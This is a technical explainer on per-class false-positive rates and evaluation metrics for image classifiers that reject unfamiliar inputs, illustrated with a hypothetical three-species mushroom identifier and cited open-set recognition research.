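# Per-class false-positive rates in classifiers that reject unfamiliar inputs

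## How a classifier refuses an input

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Most research on rejection concerns image classifiers, which take a photograph and return a label such as a digit, a traffic sign or a species. Developers train the program on labelled examples, and the classes in those examples are its known classes. In use, it also receives unknown inputs, which belong to none of them. A classifier with a reject option can label such an input "unknown", but it still assigns some unknown inputs to known classes. Each of these errors is a false positive, and the per-class false-positive rate measures how often they occur for each known class.

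The reject option is older than modern neural networks. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow set out the theory for inputs that lie between two known classes. Unknown inputs became a separate research subject much later, when Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalised "open-set recognition" in 2013. The related term "out-of-distribution detection" dates from 2017.

### The closed-set assumption

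A hypothetical mushroom identifier is trained on photographs of three species: the edible chanterelle, the toxic fly agaric and the deadly death cap. People use it in woods where many other species grow. Without a reject option, the identifier has only three possible outputs, so it labels every photograph as one of those species, even if the photograph shows a different mushroom or a boot.

Ordinary classifiers rest on the closed-set assumption, which holds that every input will belong to one of the known classes. If that is true, returning the most likely class is correct. Most evaluations make the same assumption, as Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *GHOST*, so a high score on them doesn't show how a classifier handles any other input.

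*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) explains geometrically why a classifier can give an unfamiliar input a known label. The classifier divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the regions have no outer edge. One simple design assigns each input to the class whose average training example is nearest, so an input gets a class however far it is from all the averages. The problem is worse with a support vector machine, which separates two classes by a plane and treats distance from the plane as confidence. An unfamiliar input far from the plane can therefore be labeled with more confidence than a typical training example.

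Neural networks also assign known classes to unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on handwritten digits will assign a digit to a letter, as Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) note in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured the probability such a network attached to its chosen digit. It averaged 91% for images of random noise and 92% for letters in printed typefaces, but only 86% for real digits that the network misread.

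### From logits to a name or a rejection

Inside a neural network the decision runs through a few fixed steps. The early layers turn the photograph into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer combines the features into one number per known class, called a logit, and a higher logit means a better match with that class. The mushroom identifier computes three logits, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃. The class with the highest logit is the best class:

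$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k z_k$$

A closed-set classifier stops here and returns the name. A rejecting classifier also computes a score *s*(*x*), a single number for how well the input *x* fits the best class, and compares it with a threshold θ that the developer has fixed in advance:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \hat{k} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{"unknown"} & \text{if } s(x) < \theta \end{cases}$$

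If the highest class score is at or above the threshold, the classifier assigns the input to that class. Otherwise, it rejects the input.

The two simplest scores come straight from the logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the score is the largest of them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

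The maximum logit skips that conversion:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

Both scores go with the same name, because the highest logit always yields the highest probability. They differ over whether to accept it. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits: add five to all three and the probabilities stay where they were. The maximum logit keeps the overall level and ignores the gaps. With invented logits for four photographs, a softmax threshold of 0.9 and a logit threshold of 6, the consequences look like this:

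| Photograph | Logits (chanterelle, fly agaric, death cap) | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear chanterelle | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999, accept | 9, accept |
| An unknown species unlike all three | 3, −4, −5 | 0.999, accept | 3, reject |
| A blurred death cap that could pass for a fly agaric | 1, 8.2, 8 | 0.55, reject | 8.2, accept |
| An unknown species that resembles the chanterelle | 8, 1, 0 | 0.999, accept | 8, accept |

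The species unlike any known class matches all three poorly, but it matches the chanterelle best, so its softmax score is indistinguishable from that of a clear chanterelle. The blurred death cap matches two known classes well, so softmax splits the probability between them and the score drops, even though the species is familiar. Using the maximum logit instead would accept the image, but under the wrong name. Both scores accept the species that resembles the chanterelle, and no threshold on the softmax score could reject it while accepting the clear chanterelle.

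*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) recommends the maximum logit because softmax splits probability among similar classes. In a classifier with hundreds of classes, many look alike, and a familiar object can get a low softmax score merely because its exact class is hard to determine. The paper compares the two scores by the chance that a familiar picture outscores an unfamiliar one, which would be 50% with random guessing. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised that chance from 76% to 86%, averaged over five types of unfamiliar input, but about half of the gain came from computer-generated blobs. On photographs of scene types absent from the training classes, the closest test in the experiment to a new species of mushroom, the chance rose only from 61% to 64%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small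 photographs in ten fairly distinct classes, both scores achieved about 90%.

Neither score protects well against unknown inputs that resemble the known classes, so later work has looked for better ones. The basic scores can still rank inputs, though imperfectly. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network was highly overconfident about printed letters, but a real digit outscored a letter 85% of the time. A threshold only requires a ranking, so softmax values can be useful even though a value of 0.92 should not be read as a 92% chance of being right.

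Choosing the threshold is harder. A higher threshold rejects more unknown inputs, but also more members of the known classes, such as a death cap photographed from an odd angle. Mahdavi and Carvalho call this choice the critical part of every threshold method. Developers often have to choose the threshold using only examples of the known classes, because they can't collect everything their users will photograph.

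*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes dependent rejectors, which use the classifier's output, as the threshold rule above does, from separated rejectors, which filter inputs before they reach the classifier. A separated rejector is simple to build and works with any classifier. But it can only compare the input with the training data, so it helps little when an input falls between two known classes. It also acts before the classifier assigns a label, so it cannot be stricter about inputs the classifier would label "chanterelle" than about those it would label "death cap".

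### Three tasks that share a threshold

Researchers use the same rule, a threshold on the highest softmax probability, for three purposes, which is probably one reason people confuse the purposes.

In open-set recognition, a classifier must correctly name the class of any input from the known classes and reject everything else. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write *C* for the set of known classes and *U* for the set of classes not covered in training. A closed-set test draws inputs only from *C*, while an open-set test draws them from both *C* and *U*. In an open-set test, the classifier must return a probability for each class in *C*, assuming the input belongs to one of them, and a separate score for whether it does. For example, the mushroom identifier should answer "death cap" to a death cap and "unknown" to a fourth species it wasn't trained on.

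Out-of-distribution detection, in the narrow sense, only determines whether an input is unfamiliar. Such a detector could warn that a photograph is unlike the training pictures without naming any mushroom. It may also count different inputs as unfamiliar than open-set recognition does. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. A pencil drawing of a death cap is out-of-distribution for a system trained on photographs, but it still shows a known class. An open-set recognition system should name it, while a detector for every kind of shift should flag it. Flagging is better for some uses, such as the paper's example of medical images, where a model may be expected to reject anything that departs from its training data.

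Yang and colleagues regard out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition as largely interchangeable for classification, because most work on out-of-distribution detection looks for new classes and also requires known classes to be labelled correctly. They call the task of only separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs "multi-class novelty detection". In their view, the remaining difference is mostly in how methods are tested. Open-set researchers split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while out-of-distribution researchers take unfamiliar inputs from separate datasets. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found a strong correlation between the results. What the task is called may therefore not matter much for choosing a method, but it does matter for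 counting errors by class, because a detector that returns only "familiar" or "unfamiliar" gives no class label by which to sort its errors.

Selective classification instead rejects inputs that the classifier would probably misclassify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that picks a class and one that decides whether to give that answer or "don't know". The paper measures its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and the error rate among those answers. On CIFAR-10, the method chose a threshold that kept this error rate under 1% while the classifier answered 79% of the test images. All of those images belonged to one of the ten known classes. The method assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the labelled sample used to set the threshold, and this assumption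 fails when a classifier trained on three species of mushroom is given a fourth.

Classifiers also abstain for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the classifier cannot reliably tell which class is right, for example where known classes overlap. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training data. A single softmax score cannot distinguish the two, since a score of 0.55 may come from a blurred death cap or from something unlike anything in the identifier's training data. Other techniques can. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which tests each label separately and returns the set of labels that pass. With two known classes, a set containing both indicates ambiguity and an empty set indicates novelty.

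A rule built to catch ambiguous inputs sometimes catches unknown ones too, and the success of the softmax baseline depends on this. But Mahdavi and Carvalho warn that unknown inputs often lie far from any boundary between classes, where a classifier is most confident. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further, arguing that scores computed from logits show whether a prediction is unconfident rather than whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. Such a score cannot detect an unknown input that yields a confident prediction, as with the unknown species that resembles the chanterelle.

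### What one average leaves out

Accuracy on the three known species does not measure how the classifier handles a fourth. A test with unknown species can measure this, but the usual summary is a single number, the share of all unknown inputs that the classifier accepts, regardless of which known species it assigns them to.

When a mushroom identifier mistakes an unknown species for a known one, the consequences for a forager depend on which name it gives. A forager may eat a poisonous species labeled a chanterelle, but would throw away a harmless one labeled a death cap. An average false-positive rate counts both mistakes equally, and two identifiers with the same average could divide their mistakes among the names in completely different ways. The edible species need the most watching, even though the deadly ones seem the more obvious choice, because the dangerous false positives are poisonous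 mushrooms labeled as edible.

Rabinowitz and colleagues make a related complaint that overall figures in the research literature can hide classes on which a method does badly. They tested classifiers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As the threshold rose and the classifiers rejected more unknown inputs, the share of known inputs that were still named correctly varied greatly from class to class. They broke down their results by class only for known inputs. They applied the same thresholds to every class and did not calculate a false-positive rate for each, so their results don't show which names the accepted unknown inputs received.

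## What counts as a false positive for one class

Suppose a tester shows the mushroom identifier 1,000 photographs of species outside its three. Chanterelle is the best class for 600 of them, fly agaric for 300 and death cap for 100. The identifier accepts 30 photographs from each group and rejects the remaining 910. It has therefore labelled 30 photographs of other species "death cap". There are four reasonable ways to turn those 30 into a percentage, each dividing by a different group of inputs, and they give 3%, 30%, 0.3% and 24%. Any of the four could be called the death cap's false-positive rate.

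### Shares of the unknown inputs

The formula for the usual overall rate comes from Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. If *U* is the set of unknown inputs in the test, and vertical bars give the number of members in a set, the rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{|\{x \in U : s(x) \ge \theta\}|}{|U|}$$

The identifier accepts 90 of 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, so its overall false-positive rate is 9%. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) applies the same formula to diseases that were absent from a classifier's training data. A doctor can't tell from the result which familiar disease the classifier tends to name.

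Rate (a) supplies the name. It counts only the unknown inputs that the classifier accepts as class *k*, and keeps the denominator:

$$a_k = \frac{|\{x \in U : \hat{k}(x) = k,\ s(x) \ge \theta\}|}{|U|}$$

This is the per-class false-positive rate in its plain sense, and the term without further qualification means this one. Since every accepted input gets exactly one name, the rates of all the classes add up to the overall rate:

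$$\sum_k a_k = \text{FPR}$$

Each of the three species has a rate of 30/1,000, or 3%, for a total of 9%. Rate (a) measures how often the identifier gives an unknown mushroom a particular name. If foragers submit 10,000 photographs of unknown species like those in the test, the identifier will call about 300 of them chanterelles. Because the rates add up, the same per-class limit allows a higher total when there are more classes. A limit of 1% per class holds the mushroom identifier to 3% overall, but a classifier with a hundred classes could meet it while accepting every unknown input.

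Rate (b) has a smaller denominator, which contains only the unknown inputs whose best class is *k*:

$$b_k = \frac{|\{x \in U : \hat{k}(x) = k,\ s(x) \ge \theta\}|}{|\{x \in U : \hat{k}(x) = k\}|}$$

The rate is now 5% (30/600) for the chanterelle, 10% (30/300) for the fly agaric, and 30% (30/100) for the death cap. These rates measure how well the threshold filters out unknown inputs that would otherwise be labeled *k*, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether one class should have a stricter threshold than another. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) also groups inputs by their highest logit and sets a threshold for each group.

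The rates under (b) do not add up to the overall rate. Their sum is 45%, five times the true figure, because each one refers to a different group of mushrooms. To recover the overall rate, the tester has to weight each by *q*ₖ, the share of unknown inputs whose best class is *k*:

$$a_k = q_k\, b_k, \qquad \text{FPR} = \sum_k q_k\, b_k$$

For the identifier this gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 9%. The death cap's filter accepts the largest share of the unknown mushrooms that reach it, 30%, but only 10% of unknown mushrooms reach it, so it adds 3 percentage points to the total, the same as each of the other two filters.

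Both rates depend on which unknown inputs are in the test. Suppose that autumn brings many pale species, so that death cap is the best class for 300 of 1,000 unknown mushrooms rather than 100. If the added mushrooms score like the original 100, the death cap's rate under (b) stays at 30%, while its rate under (a) triples to 9%. If they resemble death caps more closely, both rates exceed these figures. An unknown input's best class may also depend more on the background than on the object itself. *DCAC* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, cites earlier findings that networks learn the backgrounds common to a class's training images and then misclassify unfamiliar images with similar backgrounds. If most of the chanterelles in the training set stood on moss, an unknown species on moss might well get chanterelle as its best class.

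Changing the unknown inputs can change the rate greatly. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested a detector called ODIN on a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a threshold that rejected 5% of the known images. With the same network and threshold, it accepted 4% of the images from one unfamiliar collection, Tiny ImageNet, and 51% of a collection of photographed house numbers. Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023), in *LORD*, point out that *U* can also make a classifier look too good when developers have trained it with examples of things to reject. The classifier then rejects further examples of those things more easily than kinds of things absent from its training, so a rate that pools the two is too low for an application that mainly receives the absent kinds.

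Changing only the denominator can change a rate a lot. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) used photographs of 100 known and 100 unknown bird species. A classifier with a threshold on the highest softmax probability accepted 16.3% of all the unknown birds, but 44.2% of those whose highest probability was at least 0.9. Since the rule used that same probability, the threshold must have been above 0.9, and both figures must count the same accepted birds. Chen and colleagues prefer the larger figure because other software may act on a confident mistake without sending it to a person for review. That is a good reason to report it, but like rate (b), it needs the size of its group beside it, because it doesn't show how common unknown birds with such high probabilities are. Here, the two figures imply that they made up about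 37% of the unknown birds.

### Members of the other known classes

Testers of ordinary classifiers often take one class at a time and pool everything else as "the rest". Rate (c) applies this one-against-the-rest method to a test that also contains unknown inputs. If *N*ₖ is the set of all test inputs outside class *k*, unknown inputs and members of other known classes alike, then

$$c_k = \frac{|\{x \in N_k : \hat{k}(x) = k,\ s(x) \ge \theta\}|}{|N_k|}$$

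Calculating this rate also requires known specimens. Suppose the tester adds 8,000 chanterelles, 900 fly agarics and 100 death caps, and the identifier accepts 95% of each species under the right name and never confuses one known species with another. The negatives for the death cap are the 1,000 unknown mushrooms, the 8,000 chanterelles and the 900 fly agarics. The identifier labels 30 of the unknown mushrooms as death caps, so the death cap's rate is 30/9,900, or 0.3%. It labels another 30 as chanterelles, but the chanterelle has only 2,000 negatives, so its rate is 1.5%.

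The death cap's rate looks excellent because the denominator includes thousands of chanterelles, none of which the identifier takes for death caps. Rate (c) instead measures how well the classifier keeps class *k* apart from everything else in a particular test, which is sensible when the known classes are the main source of confusion. But it can hide how the classifier treats unknown inputs, and it can change even when that treatment doesn't. If the identifier began calling 1% of the chanterelles death caps, the death cap's rate would rise from 0.3% to 1.1%, even if the identifier treated unknown species exactly as before.

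Classifiers that recognise every class equally well can still differ in which classes receive such confusions. *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods* (2025) simulates a classifier with three classes of nearly equal size and no unknown inputs, which labels 70% of each class correctly. If the errors fall evenly on the two wrong classes, each class has a one-against-the-rest false-positive rate of 15%. The paper then makes errors more likely between neighbouring classes, which shifts false positives towards the middle class. In the extreme case, where the classifier mistakes members of the outer classes only for the middle class, the rates work out at 30% for the middle class and about 7% for each outer class.

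Some work leaves unknown inputs out of a class's false-positive count. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025), which concerns faults in industrial plants, defines a category's false positives as members of other known categories that the classifier assigns to it. Unknown faults that the classifier misclassifies as known conditions go into one total for all categories, so the per-category counts don't show which categories those faults were assigned to.

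### The share of names that are wrong

A forager who reads "death cap" on the screen wants to know how likely the name is to be wrong. None of the rates (a) to (c) gives the answer, because the relevant group is everything that the identifier calls a death cap. Let *F*ₖ be the number of inputs wrongly accepted as class *k* and *T*ₖ the number of its own members accepted under the right name. The share of wrong names is

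$$w_k = \frac{F_k}{F_k + T_k}$$

Statisticians know the expected value of such a share as the false discovery rate, and machine-learning researchers call 1 − *w*ₖ the precision of the class. The counts for the identifier are these:

| | Chanterelle | Fly agaric | Death cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mushrooms with this best class | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Unknown mushrooms accepted under this name | 30 | 30 | 30 |
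| Known specimens in the test | 8,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Known specimens accepted under the right name | 7,600 | 855 | 95 |
| Rate (a), share of all unknown mushrooms | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Rate (b), share of those with this best class | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Rate (c), one against the rest | 1.5% | 0.33% | 0.30% |
| Share of accepted names that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% | 24% |

The death cap has the lowest rate under (c) and by far the highest share of wrong names. The reason is that only 95 genuine death caps stand beside the 30 false ones, against 7,600 genuine chanterelles. A formula for the odds separates the two influences. Write π_U for the share of unknown inputs among everything the classifier receives, πₖ for the share of class *k*, and *r*ₖ for the share of the class's members that the classifier accepts under the right name. If the classifier doesn't confuse the known classes with one another,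 then

$$\frac{w_k}{1 - w_k} = \frac{\pi_U}{\pi_k} \cdot \frac{a_k}{r_k}$$

The left side is the number of wrong labels for each correct one. On the right, the first fraction depends on the mix of mushrooms in the wood, and the second on how the identifier performs on them. For the death cap, these fractions are 10 and 0.03/0.95, which gives about 0.32 wrong labels for each correct one, so 24% of the identifier's "death cap" labels are wrong.

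A low share of wrong names can therefore mean only that a species is common. If the forager moves to a wood with 80 chanterelles in place of the 8,000 and everything else unchanged, the identifier will accept 30 unknown mushrooms and 76 real chanterelles under that name. The share of wrong "chanterelle" labels rises from 0.4% to 28%. Rates (a) and (b) stay where they were. Rate (c) doesn't, since the fly agaric loses most of its negatives and its rate goes from 0.33% to 2.5%. A developer who can't foresee where people will use the identifier would do better to publish (a) or (b), with a description of the unknown species in the test. A promise to the forager about the name on the screen needs *w*ₖ, and also an assumption about how common each species is. (How much harm each wrong name does is a separate matter again, and none of these percentages includes it.)

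Averaging over the classes hides these differences here too. *Error rate control for classification rules in multiclass mixture models* (Mary-Huard, Perduca and colleagues, 2021) defines two error rates for classifiers that may leave an input without a label. The first is the probability that an input gets a wrong label, which for the identifier is 90 in 10,000, or 0.9%. The second is the probability that an assigned label is wrong, which is 90 in 8,640, or 1.0%. Both rates depend on how common the classes are, and neither shows that a quarter of the "death cap" labels are wrong.

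Another problem with the share of wrong names is that it can rise when the classifier becomes stricter. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), a paper on reasoning systems that may abstain from answering, shows that this happens when extra abstention removes a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose that a higher threshold for the death cap removes 6 of the 30 false ones and 38 of the 95 genuine ones. The rate under (a) falls from 3% to 2.4%, as rates (a) and (b) can only fall or stay level when a threshold rises, but the share of wrong names rises from 24% to 30%. The paper calls this share the "false positive rate", so a reader who took it for a share of unknown inputs would wrongly expect that a higher threshold could never increase it.

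### When "unknown" is the positive answer

So far a positive has meant that the classifier accepts the input. Many papers on out-of-distribution detection instead count an unfamiliar input as the positive case, because they treat the detector as an alarm. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the false-positive rate is the probability that the detector flags a familiar input. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used set of tests, counts familiar inputs as positives, so its false positives are unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts. Both conventions are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same one as *OpenOOD*, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, counts anomalies as positives.

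For a test in which every unfamiliar input is an unknown input, the two vocabularies translate as follows:

| What happens | Known inputs are positive | Unknown inputs are positive |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier accepts an unknown input | False positive | False negative, or missed detection |
| The classifier rejects a known input | False negative | False positive, or false alarm |
| The classifier rejects an unknown input | True negative | True positive |
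| The classifier accepts a known input | True positive | True negative |
| FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate | Share of unknown inputs it accepts when it accepts 95% of known inputs | Share of known inputs it rejects when it rejects 95% of unknown inputs |

The mushroom identifier accepts 9% of unknown inputs and rejects 5% of known ones, so at the same threshold its false-positive rate is 9% if "known" is the positive class and 5% if "unknown" is. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers using each convention and some that never state their choice, and they warn that FPR95 is a different metric under each. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies that cite one another switch between the two conventions without explanation. A few papers translate between them. For example, *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021)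 notes that its false-negative rate is another group's false-positive rate. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019), which covers identifying the camera model that took a picture, avoids the problem by using the terms "false known" and "false unknown". In one comparison there, a reject option lowered the false-known rate from 100% to 21%.

A paper's numbers don't always follow its stated convention. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests on medical images, treats unfamiliar images as positive but defines FPR95 as the false-positive rate when the detector classifies 95% of the familiar data correctly. Under that definition, FPR95 would be 5% for every method, because the false positives would be the 5% of familiar data that the detector wrongly flags as unfamiliar. The published figures are presumably shares of unfamiliar images that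 the detectors accept as familiar.

In statistics, "false alarm" is usually a synonym for "false positive", but Guarrera and colleagues use "false positive" for an accepted unknown input and "false alarm" for a rejected known one. Their false-alarm rate for a class is therefore the share of its own members that the classifier rejects, which is neither (a) nor (b). The table also has no row for a fly agaric that the identifier accepts as a chanterelle. This counts as a success in a test that only separates known from unknown inputs, but as a false positive for the chanterelle in rate (c).

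A false-positive rate that a paper offers "per class" may still count unknown inputs accepted under any class's name. Rabinowitz and colleagues propose F@C95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where the correct classification rate is 95% of what it would be without rejection. They note that a tester can also apply this measure to a single class. But their false-positive rate ignores which name the classifier assigns, so the death cap's F@C95 would be the share of unknown mushrooms that the identifier accepts under any of its three names when the threshold is low enough to keep most death caps.

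## ROC curves and other summaries of open-set performance

Every error rate in the mushroom example so far was measured at a single threshold. Because any threshold trades false positives against false rejections, a fair comparison of two classifiers has to cover many thresholds or use the same rule to choose one for each. A curve shows the error rates at every threshold. Most papers then reduce the curve to one number, and which of two methods ranks higher can depend on which of the usual numbers is chosen.

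### Two curves from ten photographs

Suppose a tester has photographs of five known and five unknown mushrooms. The identifier picks a best class for each and computes a score, here called score A. The tester sorts the photographs from the highest score to the lowest and moves the threshold down the list, accepting one more photograph at each step:

| Photograph | Best class | Score A | Known inputs accepted | Unknown inputs accepted | Known inputs accepted under the right name |
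|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap, blurred | Fly agaric | 0.97 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Chanterelle | Chanterelle | 0.95 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Fly agaric | Fly agaric | 0.90 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Unknown species | Chanterelle | 0.84 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Chanterelle | Chanterelle | 0.80 | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Death cap | Death cap | 0.71 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Unknown species | Chanterelle | 0.62 | 100% | 40% | 80% |
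| Unknown species | Fly agaric | 0.50 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Unknown species | Death cap | 0.41 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Unknown species | Chanterelle | 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of known inputs accepted (the true-positive rate) against the share of unknown inputs accepted (the false-positive rate). It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is too high for any input to pass. As the threshold falls, each known photograph accepted moves the curve up by a fifth and each unknown one moves it right by a fifth, until both rates reach 100%.

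The OSCR curve keeps the horizontal axis and changes the vertical one to the correct classification rate. If *K* is the set of known inputs in the test and *y*(*x*) is the true class of an input, that rate is

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{|\{x \in K : \hat{k}(x) = y(x),\ s(x) \ge \theta\}|}{|K|}$$

Dhamija and colleagues introduced the curve in 2018, adapting one from face recognition, where a system must identify people on a watchlist and ignore strangers. The curve rises only when the classifier correctly names the newly accepted photograph, so the blurred death cap at the top of the list doesn't raise it. It ends at 80%, the closed-set accuracy, which is the share of known inputs that the classifier would name correctly if it never rejected anything.

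Score B is a second score for the same photographs, with the same classifier and best classes. It gives the four correctly named photographs between 0.81 and 0.96, the unknown species 0.70, 0.64, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.21, and the misnamed death cap 0.35. Score A has the better ROC curve overall. It accepts all five known mushrooms along with only one unknown one, while score B accepts four unknown ones before the death cap. On the OSCR curve, score B is never below score A, because it accepts four correctly named mushrooms before any unknown one, compared with two for score A.

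If the classifier accepts a photograph of a death cap but misnames it, the result still counts as a success on the ROC curve, because the death cap is a known species. A forager trying to identify the mushroom would rather the classifier rejected the photograph.

### Five numbers and what they leave out

The area under the ROC curve, usually written AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen known input outscores a randomly chosen unknown one:

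$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_K) > s(x_U)\big)$$

The ten photographs form 25 pairs, each with one known and one unknown mushroom. The known mushroom has the higher score in 23 pairs under score A and in 21 under score B, so the areas under the curves (AUROC) are 0.92 and 0.84. The figure of 85% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's digits and letters was also an AUROC. AUROC does not depend on the names the classifier assigns, and it gives every part of the curve equal weight, including false-positive rates of 50% or more, at which nobody would run the system.

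FPR95 is the false-positive rate at one point on the ROC curve, where the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. With only five known photographs, the threshold must accept all five, so FPR95 is 20% for score A and 80% for score B. Like AUROC, FPR95 does not depend on which names the classifier assigns, and it does not measure performance at any other threshold.

Unlike AUROC, the area under the OSCR curve takes into account whether the classifier assigns known inputs to the correct class. It is 0.72 for score A and 0.80 for score B. Like AUROC, it is an average that includes thresholds no one would choose. Papers often report this area simply as "OSCR", and Bisgin and colleagues complain that many papers leave out how it was computed.

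F@C95 is the false-positive rate at the point on the OSCR curve where the correct classification rate has fallen to 95% of the closed-set accuracy. For the ten photographs, 95% of 80% is 76%, so the identifier must keep all four correct names, and the false-positive rates are 20% for score A and 0% for score B. Because the target is relative to closed-set accuracy, F@C95 does not show how accurate the classifier is. A classifier that names half of the known inputs correctly needs a correct classification rate of only 47.5%, and could have a very low F@C95.

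Open-set accuracy combines both kinds of success in a weighted average:

$$\text{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha\,\text{CCR}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(1 - \text{FPR}(\theta)\big)$$

The weight α is usually the share of known inputs in the test. The result is then the share of all inputs that the classifier handles correctly, by assigning a known input to its class or rejecting an unknown one. At its best threshold, score A reaches 0.80 and score B 0.90. Operational open-set accuracy, or OOSA, is the same quantity at a threshold the developer chose beforehand on other data.

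| Measure | Score A | Score B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.84 | A |
| FPR95 | 20% | 80% | A |
| Area under the OSCR curve | 0.72 | 0.80 | B |
| F@C95 | 20% | 0% | B |
| Open-set accuracy at the best threshold | 0.80 | 0.90 | B |

With the usual weight, open-set accuracy treats a needless rejection and a false name as equally bad, so the threshold that scores best depends on the proportion of unknown inputs. The identifier in the earlier example named 95% of known mushrooms correctly and accepted 9% of unknown ones. Suppose it would name 99% of known mushrooms correctly if it rejected nothing. When one input in ten is unknown, the threshold raises open-set accuracy from 89.1% to 94.6%. When one input in a hundred is unknown, the threshold lowers it from 98.0% to 95.0%, so a developer who maximised open-set accuracy would switch rejection off. A developer who cares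 more about poisonous mushrooms being given the names of edible ones has to lower α.

For unknown inputs, all five numbers depend only on the score, so, like the overall false-positive rate, they are unaffected by which class the classifier assigns to an accepted unknown input.

### A curve for each class

To draw a curve for one class, the tester needs a vertical axis that counts only that class's members. This is the *r*ₖ of the earlier odds formula, now computed at every threshold, where *K*ₖ is the set of test inputs that belong to class *k*:

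$$r_k(\theta) = \frac{|\{x \in K_k : \hat{k}(x) = k,\ s(x) \ge \theta\}|}{|K_k|}$$

There are two sensible choices for the horizontal axis. One is the overall false-positive rate, which all classes share. The other is the class's own rate, *a*ₖ(θ), the share of all unknown inputs that the classifier accepts under that class's name. The table below uses the earlier test of 1,000 unknown mushrooms and adds an invented result for a higher threshold:

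| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overall false-positive rate | 9% | 3% |
| Own rate: chanterelle | 3% | 1.2% |
| Own rate: fly agaric | 3% | 0.6% |
| Own rate: death cap | 3% | 1.2% |
| Chanterelles accepted under the right name | 95% | 90% |
| Fly agarics accepted under the right name | 95% | 85% |
| Death caps accepted under the right name | 95% | 60% |

On the shared axis, the three curves stand at 90%, 85% and 60% above the 3% mark. Each vertical line through the plot corresponds to one threshold, so the plot shows how much results differ between the known species at a common threshold. The usual OSCR curve would show 89% at the 3% mark, because chanterelles make up most of the known specimens and their result outweighs the death cap's. However, the shared axis doesn't show how the false positives were divided among the species. The classifier labelled 6 of the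 30 accepted unknown mushrooms as fly agarics and 12 as each of the other two species.

Plotted against its own false-positive rate, the death cap's curve passes through 60% at a rate of 1.2%. That point shows the trade-off for this species between keeping genuine death caps and wrongly calling other mushrooms death caps. A vertical line through the three curves no longer represents a single threshold, so the heights at which it crosses them generally aren't results that one system with one threshold would deliver. A species' own rate also remains usable as an axis if the developer gives each species its own threshold. The overall rate is then the sum of three separately adjustable rates, and many combinations of thresholds produce the same total.

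Curves plotted against each class's own false-positive rate end at different places. Even if the identifier rejects nothing, it calls only 10% of unknown mushrooms death caps, so that curve stops at 10%, while the chanterelle's runs to 60%. The areas under the curves are therefore not comparable. Dividing each rate by the share of unknown inputs whose best class is *k* gives rate (b), *b*ₖ, and extends every curve to 100%, but equal rates then no longer mean that equal numbers of unknown mushrooms were misnamed.

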